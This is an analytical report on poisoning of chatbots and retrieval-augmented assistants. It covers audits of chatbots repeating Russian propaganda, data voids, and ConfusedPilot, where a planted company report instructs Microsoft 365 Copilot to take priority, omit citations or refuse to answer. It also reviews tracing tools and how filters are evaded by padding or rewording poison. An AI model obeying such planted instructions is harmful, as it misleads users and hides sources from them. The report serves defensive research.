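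The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights organisation and publishes its own "investigations", such as one claiming that President Zelensky's circle runs cryptocurrency mines that drain Ukraine's power grid. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have imposed sanctions on it.

### The four audits

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Its analysts gave each chatbot three prompts per claim. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question about the claim, the "leading" prompt assumed the claim was true, and the "malign" prompt was meant to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither.

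Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, checked that result with 13 questions and four chatbots in April 2025. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure stories on the Pravda sites. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited the network.

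*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) is a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. It tested four chatbots in five languages with neutral, biased and malicious questions about five topics from the war in Ukraine, such as peace talks and refugees. About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source that ISD attributes to the Russian state.

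Miller, Perry and Devine (2026) studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice in *GEO for Geopolitics*, a paper for the British think tank Demos. They took 50 claims from ten of its articles, wrote questions about them in English, French and German, and collected 3,000 answers from five models.

| Audit | Questions about | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims spread by the Pravda network | Answers that repeated the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | 33% |
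| Alyukov and colleagues | False claims spread by the Pravda network | Answers that confirmed the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | General topics from the war | Answers that cited any Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Miller and colleagues | Claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice | Answers that endorsed the claim or treated the Foundation's material as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |

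Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, describes Demos's 16.6% figure as the share of answers that "fulfilled the operation's objective". Nilsson-Julien's fuller account for Euronews, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, shows that these answers either actively endorsed the claim or repeated it uncritically and presented the Foundation's reporting as one side of a real debate. The figure is therefore neither the share of answers that stated a falsehood as fact nor the share that cited the Foundation.

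Another 30.9% of the Demos answers discussed the topic without telling the user that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim. Counting every answer without a warning as a failure would give a failure rate of 47.5% from the same data.

### Why the figures differ

The audits' results depend heavily on how they score cautious answers. If a chatbot reports a false claim and only urges caution, for example by adding that nobody has verified it, NewsGuard's rules count the answer as misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues count an answer as support only if the chatbot confirms the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of lumping together false claims that chatbots repeated and claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation. That is partly unfair, because NewsGuard's published scoring counts an answer as a "debunk" if it labels the claim as misinformation, but the criticism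 does apply to answers with weaker warnings.

A newer audit shows how much scoring can affect the results. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the non-profit Global Disinformation Index (GDI), covers 128 answers from each of two models on contested or false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. But Claude presented the claim as true in only 28% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 48% for Mistral. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's. Claude also flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, three times Mistral's rate.

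Audit results also depend on how the questions are worded. In the ISD audit, Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% to biased ones and 24% to malicious ones. One malicious question came from a supposed journalist who demanded sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks, so a chatbot that cites Russian state media in reply has found the kind of source the user wanted.

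Two thirds of NewsGuard's questions were also leading or malign. NewsGuard published no separate results for the three styles of question, so readers can't tell from its 33% figure how often chatbots answered neutral questions wrongly. A chatbot may also have written propaganda because the user told it to, without finding any on the web.

The American Sunlight Project applied ISD's 18% to ordinary users and estimated that people in the EU see at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" chatbot answers about Ukraine each month. That percentage comes from a set of questions that were mostly biased or malicious. With ISD's 11% for neutral questions, the estimate falls to about 308,000. ISD counted citations, so even these answers may not contain anything false.

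The choice of claims explains some of the remaining difference. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, all 34 citations of the Pravda network were in answers to the NewsGuard questions (14) or the obscure, closely matched ones (20). The 96 answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims contained none. ISD asked about broad topics and found only two links to the network in its whole audit. GDI chose only topics with little or no mainstream coverage, which probably helps explain its high rate of repetition.

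Publishing an audit can also change the result of the next one. NewsGuard's March 2025 report explained, for example, that Zelensky had not banned Donald Trump's Truth Social app in Ukraine. When Alyukov and colleagues put NewsGuard's questions to chatbots in April, a web search could have returned that correction. Nobody has tested how much such corrections lowered their figure.

The audits also define a bad source differently. ISD includes openly official sites, such as that of Russia's foreign ministry. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that a US think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, used a broader definition and found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers about global conflicts. By contrast, Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found chatbots named the Pravda network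 as a source in only 2 of 30 queries.

### Citing a site and repeating its claims

Audits of the Pravda network's false claims differ widely on how often chatbots repeat those claims, but less on how often they cite the network. NewsGuard found links to the network's false stories in 56 of 450 answers (12%), while Alyukov and colleagues found links to any of the network's content in 8%.

In NewsGuard's audit, about 151 answers repeated a false claim, and at least 95 of them contained no link to a Pravda story. Some of these links are missing because two of the ten chatbots never show sources. But the Pravda sites copy their material from elsewhere, so a chatbot could also have taken the same claim from a Russian state news site or from its training data. It could also have repeated the claim because the question contained it.

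The results for individual chatbots in the study by Alyukov and colleagues support this. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, while Copilot made nearly all the citations of Pravda sites. Only four of the 34 answers that cited the network used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Of the other 30, about two thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, and the rest treated the Pravda story as one of several "conflicting reports". Only one of the 30 flagged a Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation.

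A citation can therefore be harmless or even useful, and counting only citations misses some bad answers. GDI found that one of Claude's two web search methods produced no citations, so the researchers had to read each answer to work out where its information came from. Claude read more high-risk Russian sites than Mistral did but handled the claims better.

The product and its settings also affect whether a chatbot searches at all. Alyukov and colleagues used the ordinary web versions of the chatbots. OpenAI told Euronews that the model Demos tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, was available only through its developer interface and had since been retired. Mistral distinguished the "raw" model in the study from its finished product, which has built-in reasoning and checks context. In these replies, neither company disputes what the tested models wrote, but the differences they describe make the 16.6% a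 poor estimate of what users of current chatbots see.

### Deliberate seeding and data voids

The two main explanations for why Russian influence sites appear in chatbot answers are deliberate seeding and data voids. In deliberate seeding, people publish false pages so that AI systems will absorb or retrieve them. A data void, an idea Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed for search engines, is a topic on which few reliable pages exist. A search on such a topic returns mostly unreliable pages, and a chatbot that relies on the search has little else to use.

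Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if grooming worked, chatbots would cite the Pravda network on all kinds of questions, while data voids would lead to citations mainly on obscure ones. They found the second pattern. They also argued that operators trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on neglected topics, but the network republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject.

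This is good evidence against the claim that Russian propaganda has "infected" chatbots in general, but much weaker evidence that nobody is seeding pages. The tests on fuller corpora in RAG Security Bench showed that seeded pages also do best where they have little competition. A network that publishes about 20,000 articles every two days doesn't need to target data voids, because some of its articles will fall into them anyway.

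| What an audit might find | If someone is seeding | If coverage is merely thin |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots cite the sites mainly on obscure claims | Expected, because seeded pages have few rivals there | Expected |
| Chatbots cite the sites on well-covered topics too | Expected only if the seeding is very effective | Not expected |
| Chatbots repeat the claim with web search switched off | Possible, if the pages entered the training data | Possible, because training data have gaps too |
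| Citations become rarer after reliable outlets cover the claim | Expected | Expected |

A page may exist because of seeding and rank highly in a search because of a data void, so both explanations can be true of the same answer.

A propagandist can even create a data void by inventing something. Lawfare gives the example of Storm-1516, a Russian operation whose false corruption stories name particular luxury properties, including a hotel and casino in Cyprus. A question that names the hotel will closely match the false story, and there may be no accurate article about a scandal that never happened. A newly invented term can create a void in the same way. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes an example from Golebiewski and boyd's work, in which data voids about "crisis actors" followed mass shootings in the US, when conspiracy theorists pushed the term into public discussion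 and people searched for it.

*Data-Void Exploits* studies what happens once a user has picked up such a term. In its example, a parent asks whether something called "Ulvexa" is safe for children. The paper counts an attack as successful if the model uses, cites or lists the attacker's page. An answer that lists the page to debunk it would therefore count as a success, whereas Alyukov and colleagues would not count it as support for disinformation.

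Some gaps in reliable coverage last only until journalists report on a false claim. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The same tools might well debunk the video if they were audited a month later.

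Proof of intent usually has to come from outside the chatbot's answers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a supposed American think tank whose website published about 100 reports in nine days. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, found that an advertising firm had created it and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The payments are much stronger evidence of a government link than any chatbot citation could be, but they don't show how many chatbot answers the site changed.

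### The dispute over the Demos report

Unlike the other audits, Miller and colleagues also examined how the Foundation's websites were built. Miller reports that 98% of the pages they checked allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. He also says the writing uses many statistics and little hedging, a style that models wrongly treat as authoritative.

*Haversack of RAG*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, accepts that leading questions about invented stories worked about one time in six, but disputes that the report shows why. It traces the crawler permission to the normal behaviour of a standard WordPress plugin, and notes that the same setting appears on Demos's page announcing the report and on the Euronews article about it.

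This objection is convincing. The setting is evidence of deliberate targeting only if it's more common on sites built for AI retrieval than on ordinary ones:

strength of the evidence = P(setting | site built for AI retrieval) / P(setting | ordinary site)

If 90% of comparable ordinary sites had the setting (an invented figure), the ratio would be 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09, and the finding would barely help distinguish between the two explanations. If only 10% had it, the ratio would be 9.8. Demos would need to audit a sample of ordinary sites to find the actual percentage. Miller's September 2026 summary repeats the 98% without such a comparison and doesn't mention the plugin.

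Another objection in the blog is that the models may have reproduced the claims from their training data instead of retrieving them. This objection is overstated, because the models cited the Foundation's material through 437 different links, which suggests that web searches did return it in many cases. But a retrieved page may not have changed the answer, especially when the question already contained the claim. The blog's remaining argument, that NewsGuard once got exactly 16.6% in an audit about Australian elections, is not evidence about the quality of either study.

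To separate these causes, researchers could ask the same model each question with web search off, with search on, and with search on but the operation's sites removed. If the false answers appeared only in the second case, the sites would be the likely cause. If they appeared in all three, the wording or the training data would be more likely. The test would not establish the publisher's motive.

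### Which sources to trust

GDI ran part of that comparison on Claude, using a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a useful effect, but Claude still agreed with some false claims when the listed sites were excluded.

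False stories also appear on sites that no such list would include. In the ISD audit, ChatGPT cited an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Wikipedia contributors using Pravda sites as references. An operator who blocks the network but trusts Wikipedia could therefore still let the network's claims through. NewsGuard adds that the network keeps registering new domains.

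A hash check would not flag a Pravda article, because the open web has no authorised version to compare pages with. The operator has to decide which publishers to trust, and people will disagree about some of them.

One option is to leave part of that decision to public authorities. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a European language model excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. They also cite decisions by Latvia's media regulator, which restricts sites linked to Russian state media. Outsiders can inspect and challenge an official list. But using one gives governments influence over what a model learns, and the list will probably lag behind a network that can add a domain in a day.

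A system can also keep a doubtful source and tell the reader where the claim came from, which ISD recommends as an alternative to blocking. GDI asked both models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. In one of its eight answers, Mistral confirmed the capture and cited the Russian defence ministry without a caveat. Claude also reported the ministry's claim, but noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the ministry and that it could find no independent confirmation.

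Claude's answer depended on recognising that several reports had one origin. That is harder with the Foundation to Battle Injustice, whose material Demos found spread across a group of sites that reinforce one another. A system that counts websites would find plenty of support for the foundation's claims, even though tracing each article to its author might lead to a single source.

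## ConfusedPilot: a false document in a company's files

A company that connects an assistant to its own files has more control over what the assistant reads than the operator of a chatbot that searches the open web, where anyone can publish. The company knows who its employees are, decides who may save files where, and can delete a false document once someone finds it. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested how well these controls protected users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents. The attacker in the study is an ordinary employee who can't alter the model or edit anyone else's files.

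### Two sales reports

The researchers invented a company that sells fleece jackets. Alice, a regional sales manager, saves a report showing that sales grew in every area. Eve, who works in Alice's division and has no say in sales decisions, saves another report with a similar title, claiming that sales have collapsed. She shares it with Alice and with Bob, the executive sales director. Bob then asks Copilot about jacket sales.

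The false report didn't fool anyone on its own. Copilot summarised Alice's report and Eve's, named both authors and linked to both files, so Bob could see the contradiction and look into it. But if Eve had written about something no other file covered, Bob would have seen only her version.

Eve's report worked much better once she added instructions to Copilot. When she wrote that the report took priority over all other documents, Copilot gave only the false version and cited only her report. When she also wrote that it should not be cited, for privacy reasons, Copilot left out the link, so Bob had no source to check. When she marked the report as confidential, Copilot refused to discuss jacket sales at all, even though Bob was allowed to read Alice's report.

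These versions combine corpus poisoning with prompt injection, so a filter that looks for commands might catch them, though not Eve's original report.

Copilot took between 74 seconds and about seven minutes to switch to the false version. The delay grew as the number of genuine documents on the subject rose from 100 to 500, and as the number of false ones rose. In a test with 500 genuine documents and five false ones, Copilot switched after just under six minutes if the attacker could open all the genuine documents. If she could open only half, it still switched, but only after almost ten minutes.

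The study is good evidence that one employee could mislead another through Copilot in 2024. It doesn't show how likely that was, because RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how quickly the attacks took effect but didn't report how often they succeeded. Some of the printed answers also combine Alice's dollar figures with Eve's percentage declines.

The team presented the work at the DEF CON security conference. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Microsoft initiated contact with them afterwards. This doesn't show whether Microsoft changed how Copilot handles conflicting, uncited or deleted files, so the results may not describe Copilot as of December 2026.

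### Why permissions don't protect the answers

Eve didn't break any access rules. She had permission to save and share a file, and she never altered Alice's. Without Copilot, her report would have misled only people who opened it, and they would have seen her name on it, but with Copilot, it could affect the answer to any colleague who had access to the file and asked about jacket sales.

Security researchers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. Eve can't write Bob's briefing herself, but Copilot uses her text when it writes the briefing.

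The number of people who can influence a user's answers depends on what that user can read:

people who can influence Bob = everyone who can write to at least one folder Bob can read

Suppose Bob can read three folders. Five people can write to the first, 40 others to the second, and 400 others to the third. All 445 could plant false information in the answers he gets, while a junior colleague who can read only the first folder is exposed to five people. Senior staff usually have the widest access, so they are exposed to the most potential attackers, and their decisions also matter most.

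Limiting what people can read reduces this exposure somewhat, but its main purpose is to keep information secret. Xu and colleagues therefore class access control as a defence of confidentiality and put corpus integrity in a separate category.

Eve's report may not violate corpus integrity under the strict definition, since an authorised person saved it through the normal process. A company can fix this by separating permission to save a file from permission to have the assistant use it. For instance, Copilot could answer sales questions only from a folder that sales managers control, or the company could require a valid signature before indexing a document. Someone then has to approve documents, though, and useful notes from people like Eve may never reach the assistant.

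### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If a false document gets in anyway, the company has to find it among possibly millions of passages. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, which works backwards from a wrong answer. Suppose Eve has saved three slightly different copies of her report, and the system retrieves five passages per question.

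1. Bob reports his question and the wrong answer.
2. RAGForensics repeats the search. The top five passages are Eve's three and two genuine ones.
3. A language model examines each passage separately, together with the question and the wrong answer. It judges whether the passage pushes towards that answer, ignoring whether the answer is true, and gives a short reason followed by yes or no.
4. RAGForensics sets aside Eve's three passages and searches again without them, so three others move into the top five.
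5. It continues until five passages have passed. The company can then delete the ones it flagged.

The repeated search matters because an attacker may have planted more passages than fit into the top five. If the company deleted only the passages Copilot had used, the next-ranked ones would take their place.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on three datasets with three attacks, including two versions of PoisonedRAG, using 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly. Its false-positive rate was 0.4% to 2.7%, and it missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages.

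The false-positive rate applies to the passages that the system examines, not to the whole corpus. If the system examines about five genuine passages per complaint, a 2.7% rate means it wrongly flags about one for every seven complaints. In a company that keeps a single authoritative file on each subject, deleting a wrongly flagged file could be a serious loss, unless someone checks before files are deleted.

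RAGForensics did much worse against attacks that make the system refuse to answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by largely the same team, reports that RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the passages planted by four such attacks on two datasets. In one example, a planted passage told the model to reply only that it could not provide misleading information. The model judging that passage treated the reply as a standard disclaimer and cleared the passage.

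The later paper's own system, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's opinion. It first collects candidates by testing passages in batches, in order of their similarity to the question, to see which batches reproduce the wrong answer. It then gives each candidate passage three scores: how similar its embedding is to the question's, how well the passage helps a language model predict the question, and how likely it makes the wrong answer. After putting the scores on a common scale, RAGOrigin averages them:

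responsibility = (similarity + relevance + influence) / 3

A clustering program then divides the candidates into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and RAGOrigin flags the high-scoring group. Across nine attacks and five datasets, its false-positive rate was at most 3%, and it missed less than 1% of the planted passages. It also remained effective against attackers who knew how it worked, including those who added genuine text to the planted passages to lower their scores.

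The clustering always produces a high-scoring group, even when nobody has poisoned the documents. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest first asking the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from the model. This check identified 97% of the errors that occurred without an attack.

Checking whether the model gives the same answer without a document would help less when a company file contains an honest mistake. If last year's price list causes a wrong answer, the model probably won't give that answer without the list, so the check will wrongly indicate poisoning. Tracing can show which document caused an answer, but not whether its author meant to deceive anyone.

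An attacker can also misuse tracing. If Eve claims that a correct answer is false, the system might flag Alice's genuine report for deletion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in RAGOrigin and recommend that a person verify the result.

### From the passage to the sentence

Deleting whole passages can remove a lot of good text. If someone inserts one false sentence into a page of safety rules, the company will want to keep the rest. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, a system that looks for the particular words responsible.

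RAGCharacter records the exact prompt behind each answer. When an answer is wrong, the system hides one passage at a time and asks the model again. If the wrong answer disappears, the hidden passage was probably responsible. The system then hides sentences and phrases within that passage, shortening the hidden text for as long as hiding it still stops the wrong answer.

Cui and Liu also report a "false-positive rate", but they define it as the share of the marked text that is harmless. If RAGCharacter marks 60 characters and 10 of them are outside the false statement, the rate is 17%. RAGCharacter's average rate was 0.3% to 13% on Natural Questions and 0% to 23% on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, which mark entire passages, averaged 93% to 98% on Natural Questions. They can still have low false-positive rates for passages, because a correctly flagged passage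 can consist mostly of harmless text.

The test included only wrong answers that matched a planted claim. On MS MARCO, 29% to 48% of the answers from one model, Gemma, matched no planted claim. Some of these may have been correct, but in practice users would also complain about the wrong ones, and RAGCharacter's accuracy on those complaints is unknown.

### Someone has to notice

All three tracing systems start with an answer that someone or something has flagged. Bob may have no reason to doubt a report of falling sales, especially if he sees no conflicting figures. If one in 20 people who receive a false answer reports it (another invented figure), an average of 20 people will have received it by the first report. Users are even less likely to report answers that are only slightly slanted. RAGForensics also can't trace attacks that aim to cause any wrong answer rather than a particular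 one.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, try to detect poisoned documents before the model answers. Their system, TRACE, looks for words that strongly influence the model and recur across the retrieved documents. With balanced settings, it detected about 88% of poisoned searches and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. In a small test where several genuine documents supported the same correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%.

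TRACE is poorly suited to a case like Eve's. With those settings, an influential phrase has to appear in at least four of the five retrieved documents, so it would normally miss a single false report. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that use a closed commercial model don't have.

Tracing also depends on good records. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin search the corpus as it is when the investigation begins, so they can't find Eve's report if she has already deleted it. A log of only file names and links wouldn't help much, since the link to her report would be dead. The log has to preserve the retrieved text itself, as RAGCharacter's does. Such a log also accumulates copies of confidential material, so the company has to protect it as carefully as the original files.

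### What deletion leaves behind

Copilot searched a stored index of the company's files, which it updated periodically. A deleted file could therefore keep affecting answers until the next update. RoyChowdhury and colleagues repeated the same question after each deletion and measured how long Copilot continued to use the missing information:

| What the user removed | Time it stayed in chat answers | Time Copilot could still put it into a new document |
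|---|---|---|
| False text, leaving the rest of the file | 74 seconds | 39 seconds |
| The whole false file | 42 seconds | Copilot could not do so |
| Genuine text, leaving the rest of the file | 183 seconds | 143 seconds |
| The whole genuine file | 164 seconds | Copilot could not do so |

During that time, an attacker could mislead Bob with a file that no longer existed. Copilot still showed a link, but it led to an error page. The delay was also a confidentiality risk, because Copilot could reveal information from a private file that someone had shared by mistake and then deleted.

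These delays lasted minutes at most, but a saved answer can last for years. Suppose Bob pastes Copilot's false figures into his quarterly plan and saves it. Eve can now delete her report, because Copilot can retrieve the same figures from Bob's plan. The plan looks more trustworthy than Eve's report, since its author is senior and wrote it in good faith. RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested a simpler combination, in which the attacker suppressed the genuine report and then deleted the false one, and found that the two attacks could work together.

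Tracing the same question again might catch Bob's plan, because RAGForensics keeps searching until five passages pass its check. It wouldn't catch a copy that ranks too low for that question but is retrieved for another, such as a question about next year's budget. It also can't check emails, printed slides or files outside the corpus.

False information can also survive in an assistant's memory of its user. If one of the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found has planted a preference there, deleting the web page from every index won't remove the preference.

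To clean up properly, a company would need to know which later documents drew on the false one. Whenever an employee saves an answer, the company could store with it a list of the passages the assistant retrieved. An investigator could then follow the figures from Eve's report to Bob's plan and to anything based on that plan. The search software would have to write this list, because text in Eve's report could make Copilot leave out its citations.

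## Filters that inspect retrieved text: twenty-one evaluations re-examined

The most common published defence inspects the passages that a search returns and discards suspicious ones before the model reads them. Tracing a false document, by contrast, begins only after someone notices a wrong answer. Filtering doesn't require knowing who wrote a document, so an operator can use it on the open web as well as on company files. It works only if poisoned text differs measurably from ordinary text. In published tests the poisoned text usually does differ, but some of the differences come from how researchers built the tests.

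### Odd wording, near-copies and contradictions

Odd wording is one clue that a passage has been poisoned. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called RAGuard, which is unrelated to the fact-checking benchmark and the 2026 output-checking defence of the same name. For each question, RAGuard fetches 15 passages instead of the usual five and splits each one in half. It then uses GPT-2, a small language model, to measure each half's perplexity, or how unpredictable its wording is. RAGuard discards a passage if its halves differ unusually in perplexity, if either half has unusually high perplexity, or if the whole passage is unusually similar to the question. It sends the best five of the remaining passages to the model that writes the answer.

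RAGuard decides what counts as unusual by computing the same scores for 1,000 random texts from the corpus, and it discards any retrieved passage that would fall in the most extreme 2.5%. The difference between the halves can be extreme in either direction, so there are four cut-offs, and together they can remove up to 4 × 2.5% = 10% of clean passages. But the published description of the similarity test must be incomplete. The 15 best matches in a corpus of 2.7 million texts will almost always be closer to the question than 97.5% of random texts are, so the test as described would discard all of them.

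In their own experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that RAGuard missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions and wrongly removed 2.8% of the clean ones.

Another clue is similarity between passages, since five texts written to support the same false answer tend to be alike. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this clue in a two-stage defence. Other systems share the name, but this is the one in the RAG Security Bench results. The first stage sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings and discards a group whose members are too similar, unless they have little wording in common. In the second stage, the model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining passages and answers from whichever source looks more reliable.

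The first stage does little against an attacker who plants only one passage, because one passage can't form a group of near-copies. With Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on Natural Questions, a single poisoned passage among five succeeded 73% of the time with no defence, 50% with the first stage alone and 9% with both stages.

TrustRAG's second stage depends on what the model learned in training. When all five retrieved passages were poisoned, TrustRAG still answered 83% of the questions correctly, and those answers can only have come from that training. Training helps with widely known facts, but it would not help with a question about a company's own price list.

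*CleanBase* (2026) applies the idea to the whole corpus rather than to search results. It links each document to its nearest neighbours and flags sets of documents that are all linked to one another. In its tests, poisoned documents for the same question were much more alike than randomly chosen clean documents. But random documents are rarely about the same subject, and real collections, such as the TREC corpus described earlier, contain many legitimate near-copies.

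A filter can also look for contradictions. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) have the model answer the question from each passage separately, while a second model checks every pair of answers for conflicts. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. For example, if three passages about the president of Peru lead to "Vizcarra" and two lead to a false name, it keeps the three. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked passages, because search engine developers have spent more than two decades making top rankings hard to manipulate.

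A hidden instruction in the top-ranked of ten passages cut an unprotected system's accuracy from 66.6% to 31.2% on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. With ReliabilityRAG, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 59.6%. But the same rule would keep the false passages if an attacker supplied three of the five about Peru.

### The question inside the poison

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, October 2026) examined how 21 published evaluations of defences had built their poisoned passages. In at least 8 of them, the passages contained the target question word for word. This practice comes from PoisonedRAG, whose code puts the question at the start of each passage to make the retriever more likely to return it. Genuine documents seldom contain a user's exact question, so a filter can score well by detecting the question without detecting the false claim.

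The eight evaluations include those of TrustRAG, RAG Security Bench and the two systems that trace whole passages, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin. In RAGOrigin's data, the question appeared in all 500 poisoned passages and in none of 9,500 clean ones. A copied question raises RAGOrigin's similarity score.

Five other evaluations used poison that stood out in some other way. In one, every clean passage had 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so counting words separated them almost perfectly. Two used differently constructed passages without the question. For the remaining six, including RAGuard's, Kumar and Sahaym couldn't tell from the published material whether the poisoned passages contained the question.

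They then tested each filter twice on the passages that Zou and colleagues had released for Natural Questions, once with the question at the start of every poisoned passage and once without it. They changed no other words. The corpus held 24,295 documents. Each filter saw the ten best matches for each of 40 questions, and about half of those matches were poisoned. The miss rate is the share of poisoned passages that a filter lets through.

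| Filter | Miss rate with the question | Miss rate without it | Clean passages wrongly flagged (with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check for the user's exact question | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5% / 2.3% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% / 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% / 15.3% |
| Contradiction check based on ReliabilityRAG | 93.5% | 86.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| Perplexity of the whole passage | 100% | 100% | 0.5% / 0.5% |

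The check in the first row only looks for the question in the passage, so it isn't a serious defence. It still beat RAGuard on both measures against the standard attack.

TrustRAG's first stage did well in both versions because the five passages were still similar without the question. That similarity also results from how PoisonedRAG works. On a medical corpus, Kumar and Sahaym padded short poisoned passages with shuffled words until they were as long as the clean ones, and the first stage's miss rate rose from 0% to 82.7%. A filter with a high catch rate can also leave the system with no passages to answer from. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the top five search results, with the question in place, it removed every passage for 84 of 100 questions.

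The poor result for the contradiction check is little evidence against ReliabilityRAG's guarantee, which assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are corrupt. When half the passages are corrupt, the attacker's passages can easily form the largest consistent set.

When an attacker leaves the question out of a poisoned passage, the retriever finds the passage less often. The drop was small in this experiment, from 99% of poisoned passages reaching the top ten to 93%. It would be larger in a bigger corpus, as in PoisonedRAG's original test, where plain false claims reached the top five about half as often as the full attack.

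### Why a good ranking can hide a failed filter

Most filters give each passage a suspicion score and block those above some cut-off, called the deployed threshold. Researchers often summarise such scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned passage scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half:

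AUROC = P(score of a poisoned passage > score of a clean passage)

AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores. Its formula doesn't include the filter's threshold, so AUROC can't show whether that threshold is in the right place.

Suppose a filter blocks every passage that scores 0.5 or more. Three clean passages score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two poisoned ones score 0.8 and 0.9. The poisoned passage scores higher in all six pairs of one clean and one poisoned passage, so the AUROC is 6/6 = 1, and the filter blocks both poisoned passages. The attacker then rewrites them, and their scores drop to 0.35 and 0.40. They still score higher than every clean passage, so the AUROC is still 1, but the filter now blocks neither.

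Something similar happened with a filter that Kumar and Sahaym trained themselves. On the medical corpus, it originally caught every poisoned passage. After they padded the poisoned passages with shuffled words, its AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of them at the deployed threshold. The poisoned passages in the training data had been short, so the filter gave low scores to long ones. Lowering the threshold until the filter wrongly flagged 5% of clean passages would have cut the miss rate to 32.1%.

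RAGuard failed differently, because its ranking of passages deteriorated. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758 as its miss rate rose from 0.191 to 0.763. Even with a threshold chosen to flag 5% of clean passages, it would have missed 79.6% of the poisoned ones. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because too many clean passages now score higher than poisoned ones.

An evaluation therefore has to give both the miss rate and the false-positive rate at the threshold the operator would use. According to Kumar and Sahaym, 12 of the 21 evaluations reported no false-positive rate at that threshold. Their table has a plain "no" for only 10, so the other two must come from three borderline entries. One of the three is RobustRAG, which doesn't flag individual passages. Even if the count is 10, nearly half of the evaluations don't report how much good text the defence removes.

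### How far to trust the re-examination

Kumar and Sahaym's experiments were small, with one retriever, four corpora (general, medical, financial and legal) of about 21,000 to 34,000 documents each, and 40 test questions per corpus. They had to generate the PoisonedRAG passages themselves from the attack's template, except on Natural Questions.

They also wrote their own versions of seven published filters and ran the original code for only two, TrustRAG's first stage and a similar filter called RAGDefender. Their version of RAGuard missed 19.1% of the standard poison, five times the rate Cheng and colleagues reported, so it may not match the original. But the rise to 76.3% comes from comparing the same program's results on nearly identical text, so it is more reliable than either figure alone.

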